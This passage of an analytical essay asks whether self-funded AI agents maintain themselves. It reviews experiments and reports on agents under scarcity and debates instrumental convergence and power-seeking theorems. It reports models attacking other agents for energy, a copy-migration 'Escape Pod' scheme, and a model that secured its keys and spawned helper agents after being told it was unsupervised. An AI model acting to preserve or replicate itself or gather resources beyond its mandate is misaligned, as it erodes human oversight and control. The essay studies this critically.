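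Montévil and Mossio introduced dependence to deal with constraints that degrade and need replacing. A cell's RNA polymerase would gradually disappear if its ribosomes stopped working, but the agent's code would stay exactly as it was if the agent stopped editing it, because the host's disk keeps it in existence. Montévil and Mossio similarly point out that a computer's components don't disintegrate when someone takes the machine apart. If the definition is applied without regard to degradation, two files on a disk can satisfy it, so it might be too permissive. The philosopher Justin Garson has made a similar complaint, that closure of constraints applies to many simple systems that nobody would call alive.

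Some of an agent's information does fade, however. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a long-running loop may replace older parts of the conversation with a summary, and later summarize the summary. A rule such as "check the price before using the expensive model" then survives only if each new summary includes it. This is more likely if the agent keeps following the rule, because the rule then keeps appearing in the recent conversation. The rule therefore needs upkeep and also shapes the activity that renews it. But it is a very small part of the agent, and other people's machines still do all the physical work.

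### *Buchnera*, an organism with the opposite problem

*Buchnera aphidicola*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids, is the opposite case to the agent because it produces itself with hardly any adaptive mechanisms. Barandiaran and Moreno say it is so close to a bare self-producing system that biologists use it as a model of minimal life.

*Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids, can replace a ribosome that breaks down, but it could do very little if conditions inside the aphid changed sharply. A self-funded agent can respond within minutes if its costs double, but if a chip fails, it has to wait for a technician or rent a different machine.

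*Buchnera* also shows that self-production can be incomplete. Its genome, sequenced in 2000, lacks the genes for making phospholipids, the main material of cell membranes, so it apparently depends on its host for material that a textbook cell makes itself. By the same reasoning, importing chips may not disqualify an AI system from being a self-maintaining agent.

The most important difference is probably that *Buchnera* imports ingredients but builds most of the machinery that works on them, while the agent imports the machinery ready-made. This difference is one of degree, and it can shrink. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria and now import nearly all their proteins from the surrounding cell. Biologists regard them as parts of the cell rather than organisms. A self-funded agent makes an even smaller share of its own machinery than a mitochondrion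 does.

Some relatives of *Buchnera* can sense food and swim toward it, and a *Buchnera* with those abilities could be an agent under the 2009 definition. Better regulation would not make a self-funded AI agent meet that definition, because the system would handle money more adaptively but still make none of its own machinery.

### What paying its own way changes

When Barandiaran and Almendros concluded that language models are not agents, they were judging models like the one behind ChatGPT, which someone else pays for. Self-payment affects some of their reasons more than others:

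| Their reason for denying agency | Does self-payment remove it? |
| --- | --- |
| People keep the model in existence | No, the agent pays them but they still do the work |
| The model's activity doesn't affect the model itself | No, the weights stay the same, although the loop's files and balance change |
| It is hard to say whether the system is the text, the network or the hardware | No, self-payment adds a wallet and suppliers to the possibilities |
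| The hardware runs the same way whatever it is processing | No, although the host may cut off an agent that doesn't pay |
| The model has no tendency to run down | Partly, because its activity now stops if it earns too little |
| Its goals and its measure of error come from outside | No |
| It doesn't notice its mistakes unless someone asks | No, although an agent loop can notice some by reading error messages |
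| It only reacts to prompts and keeps no internal state | No, although a loop with files and scheduled checks largely removes this |

Most of the improvement comes from the loop and its files, not from the payments. An otherwise identical agent with a sponsor paying all its bills would do equally well on every row except the one about running down.

Barandiaran and Almendros list five kinds of addition that engineers use to turn a language model into an agent: longer memory, planning, checking its own output, using tools and working with other agents. They accept that these make the model somewhat less passive, because it can write text that changes what it does next. But they hold that the additions help only with interactional asymmetry, so the system still isn't an individual with norms of its own.

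The bare model has been compared to Leonard Shelby, the main character of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his plans. The comparison works better for memory than for agency. Shelby has a body that needs food and rest regardless of what he remembers. A language model's files would have to help create an agent, rather than help one that already exists, as Shelby's notes do.

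### How much self-production is enough?

Some theorists think that only material self-production counts as self-maintenance. Mossio and Bich accept that systems made of several organisms, such as ecosystems, might achieve closure, but they consider closure outside the living world "highly unlikely". The main argument is that matter decays without anyone deciding that it should. A cell's parts fall apart unless it keeps working, which gives it a standard it can fail to meet. If a system's parts would last just as well without its work, it is hard to see why that work should matter to it.

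On this view, an agent does not maintain itself by paying rent, which only gives it a better-controlled flow of money, or by rewriting its code, which would have lasted anyway. An agent that also controls hardware and power comes closer, but it switches generators on and off rather than making or repairing them. To qualify, the system would need machines that could replace worn chips, batteries and generators, and also replace one another. The self-maintaining system would then be the whole complex of factories and power stations. The agent loop might regulate that complex, as a nervous system regulates an animal, without being self-maintaining itself.

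Barandiaran and colleagues allow habits, as well as metabolism, to count as self-maintaining. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a mesh of habits that lasts because the person keeps acting on them. For someone who sees themselves as a philosopher, writing a bad paper is a failure by the standards of that identity, even if it doesn't affect their health. If habits can support norms in this way, an AI system might not need to make its own chips to count as a self-maintaining agent.

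An agent might sell translations on a marketplace that counts only the past 90 days of ratings. Good work keeps its rating up, the rating brings in orders, and the agent uses customers' corrections to update its summary of how to translate well. If orders stopped, its ratings would expire and its summary would become outdated. Losing its ratings would also stop the orders. These processes sustain one another and would run down if separated, as the 2009 definition requires.

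This is a stronger case than the agent's rent payments, but the self-maintaining system here might be the translation business rather than the loop. The business could continue if a human translator took over the account, customers and notes. The same agent could also switch from translating to designing logos and stay solvent. Showing that the agent was the individual would require finding habits that belonged to the loop itself, stayed intact across different jobs and faded when it stopped exercising them. Such habits are conceivable, and the repeated summaries show roughly how they might work.

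If habits are enough to make a system a self-maintaining agent, paying rent for its compute still doesn't qualify it by itself. Rewriting its own code could count if the edits belonged to a set of practices that kept one another going. Controlling the hardware and power would make those practices more secure, but the practices wouldn't sustain one another any more than they already did.

The remaining possibility is that closure comes in degrees. Montévil and Mossio treat closure as yes-or-no, but they propose a "tendency to closure" that has degrees, to tell apart organisms that depend on each other. They imagine a region of space V that starts inside one cell and grows, and count the dependencies K(V) inside it. The count rises quickly as the region takes in the cell, levels off at the cell's edge, and rises again when the region reaches another cell. *Buchnera* would presumably appear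 as a dense cluster inside the aphid. A self-funded agent would appear as a few links between files inside a data centre, with most of the important links leading out to factories and staff.

A count like this needs some care. An agent could have a thousand notes that all refer to one another, and the total would look impressive even though none of them helps to replace a chip. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, avoid a single score. They describe a profile with four conditions, which need not appear in a fixed sequence:

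- autonomy, in which a system regenerates its own constraints
- goal-directedness, in which it tends to keep itself viable
- agency, in which it adjusts its exchange with its environment in anticipation of what may happen
- open-endedness, in which it can change the norms and variables that define its future survival

A self-funded agent that looks for work before its money runs low shows something like anticipation but has almost no autonomy, while *Buchnera* has autonomy and very little anticipation. López-Díaz and Gershenson also describe agency as arising from within, so anticipation that serves an assigned norm would not count as agency.

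The positions lead to these verdicts:

| | Pays its rent | Also rewrites its code | Also controls hardware and power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Material self-production is required | Not self-maintaining | Not self-maintaining | Not self-maintaining unless it also makes and repairs the equipment |
| Closure of habits or social processes is enough | Not self-maintaining on this ground alone | Possibly, if the edits help to sustain practices that would otherwise fade | No change, except that its practices are safer |
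| Closure comes in degrees | Hardly any closure | A little more | More, to the extent that it repairs and replaces parts |

Paying rent is not sufficient under any of these positions. The case for material self-production is the most secure, because we know that cells meet its standard and can see why failure matters to them. But it is too early to rule out the habit-based alternative, since human habits seem to create norms that don't reduce to bodily survival. That alternative would be more convincing if an agent had practices that decayed when it neglected them and that it restored without being told to.

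A tester can check whether an agent rebuilds what keeps it running by damaging one item at a time and watching what happens. If somebody deletes half of the agent's notes, the agent might rebuild them from its correspondence with customers. It might also restore them from a backup, which counts as repair if the agent made the backup and keeps it current. Cells repair damaged DNA in a similar way, by copying from an intact strand. But if the host's nightly backup restores the notes, the agent hasn't repaired them.

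For hardware repairs, the tester should trace each repair to its last step. Suppose an agent that controls a small data centre notices a failing disk, moves its files, orders a replacement and books a technician. This is good regulation and may save the agent, but a technician fits the disk, a factory makes it, and neither depends on the agent to keep working. If a robot fits the disk instead, the tester can disable the robot and see who or what repairs it.

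## Reading the behaviour of agents that run short of energy or money

Several research groups have let AI agents run short of energy or money and recorded what the agents did. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, used a simulated world of 30 by 30 squares. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move one square and 1 to stay put. Some squares hold food that provides 50 units. An agent that runs out of energy dies, meaning the program removes it. At each step, the language model controlling an agent receives the agent's energy level, a list of what is nearby and its own notes from the last three steps. It can then move, stay, reproduce, send a message, give energy to a neighbour, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

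The instructions never ask the agent to survive, but they warn that it will die if its energy drops below zero and mention that it can "attack and kill other agents" for their energy. They also ask it to describe its thoughts and feelings at every step.

### Two agents with nothing to eat

In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and gave energy away in 83.3% of trials. Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence telling the model that it was a player in a simulation game, and GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%.

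In another test, the agent had to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. GPT-4o always complied when the route was safe, but it complied in only 33.3% of trials when the route crossed a poison zone and the instructions warned that stepping on it would soon be fatal. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared | Complied despite poison |
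| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |

Masumori and Ikegami do not state how many trials they ran, but it was almost certainly six per condition. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the averages are also consistent with six trials. With the game sentence, for example, GPT-4.1 mini shared energy in 16.7% of trials, with a mean of 2.83 shares per trial and a standard deviation of 6.94. One trial with 17 shares and five with none would give exactly those figures.

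GPT-4o attacked five times out of six without the game sentence and once out of six with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up about 8% of the time. The zero counts are no more reliable, since a model that attacks in 30% of cases has about a 12% chance of not attacking in any of six trials. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

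A model with a general drive to stay alive should try to survive in both tests, and only GPT-4o appears to. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half its trials but walked into the poison every time it was told to. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave away energy it needed but usually refused to enter the poison. Masumori and Ikegami nevertheless conclude that some models have genuine survival instincts.

The poison test is also ambiguous, because an agent that stayed out of the poison may have been protecting itself or may have seen no point in setting off. The models that always complied got about 6.7 squares north on average, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe route, which suggests that the poison killed them on the way. If so, an agent that stayed out gave up a task it could not have finished.

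Neither agent in the two-agent test could be saved, which is a different weakness in a test of adaptivity. An agent with 20 units can stay put for 20 steps, and killing its neighbour at once gives it at most 20 more. On Barandiaran and Egbert's map, both agents started in the terminal region. They could see only a few squares around them, so they may not have detected this, and some pairs searched for food together until both died. The test can show what a model tries when it is about to die, but not whether it would have detected a shortage early enough to prevent it.

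Some results from easier conditions are evidence against a survival drive. When food was plentiful, GPT-4o mini agents reproduced without being told to. Reproducing used 150 units of energy, and most of the agents did it when they had little more than that. An agent left with so little energy will die within a step or two unless it finds food. Few died, because food was easy to find, but an agent that put its own survival first would have kept a reserve.

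In a world with two rich patches of food, GPT-4.1 mini agents stopped moving once they had plenty of energy, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. The GPT-4.1 mini agents came closer to what Di Paolo's definition requires, because their behaviour changed with their own state. However, the population had by then reached its limit of 60, so the agents could no longer reproduce, and they may have stopped because they had no further use for energy.

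### Later experiments on scarcity

*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) compares agents under scarcity, moderate supply and abundance, and lets them share fairly, transfer resources or exploit an option that harms humans. Comparing supply levels matters because an agent that attacks when it is starving might also attack when it is well fed. Masumori and Ikegami's earlier two-agent test has no well-fed pair for comparison.

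In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents die when their energy or fixed lifespan runs out, and the program shows them how much of each is left. Two agents repeatedly stole energy from each other until one started a log of the thefts and then withdrew. In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents also needed energy to keep operating, but they produced things, traded and gave each other temporary support without explicit economic instructions. Scarcity alone evidently doesn't determine whether agents fight or trade.

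In most of these worlds, an agent can deliberate for pages about whether to spend 2 units on a move without using up any units. *The Energy Society* (2026) instead charges agents for every token, or piece of text, that they generate. This is much closer to the position of a self-funded agent, which has to spend money to work out how to save it. Larger models consistently spent more than they gained, even when they paid no surcharge for their size, while smaller ones were unexpectedly resilient. The paper uses "survival" only as an analogy and does not suggest that the agents are alive.

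### OpenLife and the deleted instruction

In the OpenLife project, Masumori and colleagues ran the experiment outside a simulation. They gave six agents real accounts, memory and tools, and followed them for about twelve weeks in 2026. Two agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on a smaller local model. The researchers' idea of autonomy comes partly from Di Paolo.

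The agents changed their behaviour as their money ran down. When mass posting brought little response, they turned to writing that only they could produce and to platforms that suited them better. They also planned for the loss of an agent's host. Under a scheme they called Escape Pod, an encrypted copy of the agent could move elsewhere once the group confirmed that the host had died. Unlike GPT-4o in the grid world, none of the agents tried to seize resources or escape containment, at least under close supervision.

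It is much harder to tell why they did these things. The software that OpenLife is built on normally instructs an agent to have no independent goals and not to pursue "self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". In late April the researchers deleted this instruction and described each agent as artificial life living in the real world. They also changed the speaker labels in its transcripts from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other". Messages that nobody had prompted within the previous 15 minutes then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues think the new wording probably caused much of this rise, but they were also changing other parts of the system and can't separate the effects.

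People also made some of the corrections. Early on, a timer woke the agent sami every five minutes, and the agent spent most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep. Sami recorded the problem, but it was the researchers who lengthened the interval. They later let agents set the interval themselves. That would be a good place to test for adaptivity, by checking whether agents sleep longer when their budget is shrinking.

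When the starting balance of 600 dollars ran out, the researchers began paying a basic income of 15 dollars a day, from 9 May. Total activity fell, which could be a sign of thrift, but a spending cap reduces spending whether or not the agent regulates anything. A matched group with the same prompts and an unlimited budget would help to distinguish thrift from the effect of the cap.

In mid-June a stranger paid 5 dollars for a book of sami's essays, enough for eight hours at 15 dollars a day. It was the first income any of the agents had earned outside a task the researchers assigned. Masumori and colleagues observe that a model that is good at solving the problems it is given is much weaker at finding problems whose solution would keep it going. They also blame the phone checks and puzzles meant to keep out bots, which make it hard for an agent to open an account on the internet.

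### Spore.fun and the half-million-dollar rule

Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network launched in December 2024, put agents under more direct financial pressure. Each agent issues a meme coin, a cryptocurrency whose price depends mostly on online attention, and pays for its computing from the proceeds. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) reports that an agent may create a child once all its coins together are worth 500,000 dollars. If the coins don't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent destroys itself.

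An agent could therefore have enough money for a year of computing and still end within two weeks because of a target that its designers chose and that has little to do with what it needs to run. In OpenLife, by contrast, the budget at least represents the cost of the model calls.

The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations. By 18 May 2025 only the original was still running, with 114,072 dollars in its wallet. That would pay for a lot of computing, so this may be the best-documented agent to have raised more than it spent. But its money came from people speculating on a coin, and Hu and Rong found that bursts of online hype could matter more to an agent's early prospects than anything in its code.

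The most impressive defence against a threat came from the developers, who noticed the danger and designed the response. Traders and bots known as snipers were buying up each new coin the moment it appeared, which left the young agent without a market. The developers first spread the launch money over seven candidate coins. Later they had the parent agent start several launches, abandon any that looked suspicious and announce only one that attracted normal buyers. If anything here was adaptive in Di Paolo's sense, it was the agents and developers together.

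Hu and Rong themselves attribute the agents' drive to survive to their programming. They also describe two agents with identical code, Adam and Eve, that disagreed about whether humans should have a say in the design of the agents' offspring. The difference came from what each had stored in memory after a couple of weeks on social media. Internet users also found that they could make an agent repeat an insult by sending it often enough, so preferences that look like an agent's own character may come from what people send it.

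### Does any deployed agent cover its costs?

The best figures from 2026 come from iLands, a platform where users create agents that look for paid work. PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026), the company's own announcement, says that reasoning, messages and tools use tokens, which are also the platform's currency. An agent that runs out of tokens goes dormant but keeps its memory and possessions. By September the company counted more than 81,000 active agents, according to Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026).

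Inc. Russia, summarizing a report in *Nature*, quotes the founder, Kaixin Tang, as saying that users still buy about 80% of the agents' tokens. The agents as a group are therefore far from paying for themselves, though some individual agents might. If ten agents each use $10 worth of tokens and users buy $80 worth, the other $20 could come from two agents covering all their costs or from all ten covering a fifth of theirs. Because iLands agents can hire one another, some of what they earn may be tokens that a user bought for a different agent.

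*AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reports that agents looking for customers emailed journalists and academics, offering to check an article for 20 dollars or to explain what an AI agent is. Many wrote that they weren't making any money. Others suggested that reporters cover how agents were selling and almost nobody was buying.

AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* (2026) offers broader but weaker evidence. In the 30 days to 2 December, 96,056 services with measured use handled calls worth 74,931 dollars at advertised prices, or about 78 cents per service. The total does not measure money received, and it leaves out costs. Many of the services may not be self-funded agents. Still, an agent that spends 8 dollars a day would need to earn roughly 300 times that average to break even.

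Lack of business skill may not be the main obstacle. *CoffeeBench* (2026) put models in charge of a simulated coffee roaster for 90 days and told them to maximize net income. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 15,925 simulated dollars on average, and its model calls cost about 42 real dollars. GPT-6 Astra made 14,369 simulated dollars, and its calls cost about 116 real dollars. These results partly provide the joint measurement of income and cost that Qu and colleagues found missing. But the customers were simulated, and the cost of the calls was not deducted from the income the models had to maximize, so they gained nothing by spending less on calls.

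The remaining evidence is anecdotal. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, by samiopenlife, is a self-published diary in the voice of the OpenLife agent sami. It reports a single 50-dollar contract in the second week, followed by banned accounts and rejected bids. The diary gives a budget of 30 dollars a day, whereas Masumori and colleagues report a basic income of 15. The 2,370 dollars is exactly 79 times 30, so it is probably the total budget for the period, not the sum of actual bills. The 50 dollars might have come from a task the researchers arranged, which would explain why they don't count it as the agent's first independent income.

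Running Unattended, another self-published log, follows an AI operator with 100 dollars and 60 days to earn 10,000. The operator had earned nothing by the end of its second day, which is too early to mean much. Another AI-run business mentioned in the log still had no revenue after about 200 days, according to its site.

OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다*, a South Korean news story, reports a developer's account of a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon. The developer told several models, including this one, that their owner had died and that they needed nobody's permission. Gemini 4 Neon reportedly checked the bank balance and the date its subscription would expire, saved its keys elsewhere, opened a cryptocurrency wallet and started about 40 helper agents. They won about 5 dollars in online contests within 30 hours. If the account is accurate, the model anticipated losing access as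 well as running short of money, which is more than the Automaton's tiers do. The story gives no figure for what the helpers cost to run.

None of these sources documents a deployed agent that covered its full costs for months by selling to customers. Such agents may well exist unreported, since the owner of a profitable one has little reason to publish its accounts.

### Words, imitation and need

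The drop in GPT-4o's attacks, if it is real, has at least two explanations. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the model took the default version as a real threat and became less aggressive once it believed it was playing a game. This isn't unreasonable, since people behave differently in games. But only the text differed between the two versions. The available energy, the energy used by actions and the rule about dying were the same, so the simplest reading is that the model continued each text in a way that seemed to fit. The change in text doesn't affect every model alike, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's attack rate stayed the same.

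Masumori and Ikegami's preliminary wording experiments slightly support their interpretation. Replacing "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack" changed the agents' behaviour little. Removing the word "die" would have been a more informative test.

Masumori and Ikegami believe that the models picked up survival habits from human writing, which is full of them. According to Fast Company Middle East, the philosopher Henry Shevlin made a similar point after an AI agent emailed him, saying that models tend to talk about consciousness because the people who wrote their training data do. Mint reports that an iLands agent emailed the researcher Toby Walsh to offer him a portrait for 20 dollars and described the payment as vital to its survival. An iLands agent without tokens goes dormant with its memory intact, so the email, which sounds like a starving artist's, doesn't describe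 the agent's situation very well.

A habit copied from human writing can still keep an agent from running out of energy or money. It becomes a problem when it follows the words in the prompt and ignores what the agent needs. In the grid world, the agent can respond only to the words, because the model knows its energy only as a number in the text. If the researchers had secretly changed the program so that agents carried on as usual below zero, an agent would have read the same text and done the same things until its energy fell below zero, even though it no longer needed any.

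The case supports the warning by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde that behaviour alone is weak evidence of agency, since two systems can behave identically while only one of them depends on what it is protecting. The OpenLife agents faced a practical version of this problem when they tried to distinguish autonomous agents from people prompting a model by hand and posting the results. Reading the posts wasn't enough, so they settled on an agent's record of running on its own budget, together with other evidence such as signatures from agents that already knew it.

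Behaviour that looks spontaneous may also result from instructions. Tang reported that a review had found no platform directive behind the iLands emails. That may be true, but users give the agents goals, and the platform charges them for every thought. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) includes a case in which the agent states its assignment. A self-described Claude agent wrote that it had received a server, 4.75 dollars and 24 hours to turn the money into 10 dollars. Someone who saw only its efforts to earn money might have thought it was trying to survive.

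### Measurements that would help

The most useful experiment would vary the wording and the real consequence separately. The agent needs a way to learn the consequence before it happens, such as records of what happened to earlier agents that ran out of money.

| What the prompt calls an empty balance | What the records show | An agent that follows the wording | An agent that follows the consequence |
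| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | Earlier agents stopped for good | Economizes | Economizes |
| Death | A sponsor refilled the account each time | Economizes | Carries on |
| A zero balance | Earlier agents stopped for good | Carries on | Economizes |
| A zero balance | A sponsor refilled the account each time | Carries on | Carries on |

The second and third rows separate the two kinds of agent. An agent that follows the consequence would not necessarily have a norm of its own, since it might be economizing for the sake of a task, but it would be responding to its circumstances rather than to a dramatic word. Researchers would need many more than six trials. They would need about 40 in each condition to have a good chance of telling an agent that economizes half the time from one that does so 80% of the time. They should also use current models and include starting positions from which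 the agent can recover.

The greatest need for deployed agents is complete accounts, kept for each agent over many months. These should list payments from outside customers separately from owners' top-ups, sales of the agent's own cryptocurrency and payments from other agents. They should also include human labour. In OpenLife, people created accounts, repaired failures and made changes that the agents requested, none of which appears in an agent's model bill. An agent that earns 10 dollars a day and spends 8 appears to make about 60 dollars a month, but it would only break even once the accounts included an engineer paid 60 dollars an hour to spend an hour a month fixing its logins.

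## Telling self-maintenance from gathering resources for another goal

Complete accounts would show whether an agent makes a profit, but not why it wants the money. It might want the money to keep itself running or to pursue some other goal, as when a person saves for a house. Gathering resources because they help with another goal is called instrumental resource acquisition. Writers on AI risk have argued for almost twenty years that advanced AI systems will tend to do this, and their arguments don't require the system to be a self-maintaining agent.

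### Why almost any goal gives a reason to keep running

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", including drives to survive and to acquire resources, unless someone explicitly counteracts them. A system with a harmless goal could therefore still do harm.

Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent with a goal that extends into the future is more likely to achieve it if it is still running later to work on it. It therefore has a reason to keep running, even if its designers gave it no concern for its own survival. It also has a reason to gather energy, matter and computing power, because these are useful for almost any goal, whether calculating the digits of pi or making paperclips. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, because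 agents with very different final goals converge on the same intermediate ones.

Bostrom dislikes the word "drive". Most people file a tax return because not filing would cause trouble for their other plans, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to file. An agent could likewise pay its hosting bill because losing its hosting would interfere with its other goals.

He also qualifies the claim. A superintelligence with no rivals and very efficient ways to gather resources might go on gathering them indefinitely, but an agent without such efficient means may find that gathering more isn't worthwhile. Current self-funded agents, which have trouble earning 8 dollars a day, are much closer to the second case.

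### What the power-seeking theorems add

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. A reward function represents a goal by assigning a number to every state. Turner and colleagues asked which actions are best under most reward functions.

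For example, suppose an agent can either shut down for good or keep running and settle permanently into one of two other states, working or idling. Only the reward in its final state counts. If each of the three final states is given a random reward between 0 and 1, shutting down will be the best option one time in three. If a running agent could settle into any of 99 final states, shutting down would be best one time in a hundred.

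The proof doesn't depend on the rewards being random in this way. If a reward function makes shutting down best, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for working gives a function that makes staying on best. Every function that makes shutting down best has a partner of this kind, so shutting down can't be best in a majority of the ways to rearrange the same rewards.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over reward functions:

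POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, with later rewards counting for less according to γ, a number between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent can't change it. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the example, being shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A running agent that can stay in its state or move to the other has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

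The theorems apply to the video game Pac-Man. A player caught by a ghost can reach only the "game over" state, whereas a surviving player can reach thousands of others. Avoiding the ghosts is therefore better under most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

The result about shutdown is a theorem, but the step from there to gathering resources is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues also caution that trained systems rarely behave optimally, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes the requirement of optimal behaviour and extends the results to many decision procedures that someone can redirect toward different outcomes by changing a setting, such as the goal.

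The agents in these proofs do not have to maintain themselves. An optimal policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, and shutdown is a state the agent cannot leave. Pac-Man, for example, does not repair himself or make the maze he runs through, and the program keeps running after a ghost catches him. A system can therefore have a reason to avoid shutdown without meeting any of the conditions for a self-maintaining agent. Conversely, *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives in aphids, rebuilds itself without reasoning that survival would serve a goal.

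### What the critics dispute

An agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow observes that a billion dollars would help him with his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the money less than the time it would take. Likewise, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse if it first stopped to gather resources.

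David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that even if many agents pursue power, they may not pursue it to the point of catastrophe. He could use more money, for example, but wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise argues that even if survival is useful to an agent, this does not by itself imply that the agent will seriously resist shutdown.

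Gallow tested the idea by supposing that an agent's desires are random. In a single decision between two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one. We can learn little about gathering resources from this result, because the reason to gather them is to be better placed for later decisions, and this case has none. When Gallow considered sequences of decisions, he did find a bias toward choices that leave more choices open.

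But a bias toward more choices can lead an agent to risk its own survival. In Gallow's example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with one chance in six of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. More of the possible plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent that has random desires and settles on a whole plan in advance will usually play.

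Thorstad objects to the counting in the theorems. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who would rob her, but it doesn't follow that the original person could easily have turned out that way. Upbringing doesn't rearrange values at random, and neither does AI training. Turner and colleagues partly agree, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

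The count also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. In the three-state example, if 98 sheep-counting states replaced shutdown, staying on would be best in only 2 cases out of 100. It seems right that an agent would value all the sheep-counting states much alike, so they shouldn't count as 98 separate chances. But by the same reasoning, we can't simply count the states open to a running agent either.

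In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) answers an earlier version of this critique, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), by dropping Markov decision processes. Tarsney measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. If one option widens that range in every direction, any agent that maximizes expected value and prefers some outcomes to others will choose it. More money, energy or compute could have this effect, although Tarsney admits that this requires some idealization.

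Many options can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome will choose the first option, because it can avoid that outcome for certain. An agent that likes only one outcome will choose the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. A self-funded agent faces this kind of choice when it can spend its savings on a backup server or on a risky new business, and we can't predict its choice without knowing something about its goal. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which an agent renting one server does not have.

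*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow without assuming random goals, but concedes that an argument for only the direction of an effect, not its size, gives "an incentive, not a prediction". *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) also treats convergence as conditional, and examines saved versions of the language model OLMo-3. A second model scores how far OLMo-3's answers show instrumentally convergent reasoning. This is a sensible way to begin collecting evidence, but what a model writes about gathering resources may differ from what it does when it has money to spend.

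Most of this dispute is about catastrophe. But we can explain why an agent is looking for customers with only the modest claim that agents often pursue money when it helps them and doesn't require too much sacrifice. Thorstad accepts that people do this, and that he does too, since he hopes to be paid every month.

### Four differences

An agent that regulates its own continuation and one that gathers resources for another goal may both save money and look for work. They differ in these ways:

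| | Regulates its own continuation | Gathers resources for another goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where does the need come from? | Its own organization, which would otherwise break down | The goal, if reaching it takes resources |
| When does it have enough? | When it is safely away from the limit of its survival | When more would no longer help the goal enough to justify the cost |
| What happens once the task is done? | The need remains | The need ends, unless the goal is open-ended |
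| What if stopping serves the task best? | It has a reason to continue | It stops |

Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity requires a system to act when it is close enough to its viability boundary, but it doesn't specify a best state. Adaptivity therefore doesn't imply that a system will seek as many resources as it can get, though people often expect this of a system that looks after itself. An agent with 1,000 dollars and an income that covers its costs may be so far from the boundary that it has no reason to look for 10,000.

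Uncertainty makes it harder to say how much an agent needs to maintain itself. Suppose an agent gains a dollar on 60% of days and loses a dollar on the other 40%. If it starts with k dollars, its chance of ever running out is (40/60)^k, which is about 13% with 5 dollars, 1.7% with 10 and 0.03% with 20. An agent that tried to make its survival as likely as possible would never have enough, because each extra dollar helps a little. But maximizing the chance of survival is itself an open-ended goal, and an adaptive system can stop saving at 20 dollars and turn to something else.

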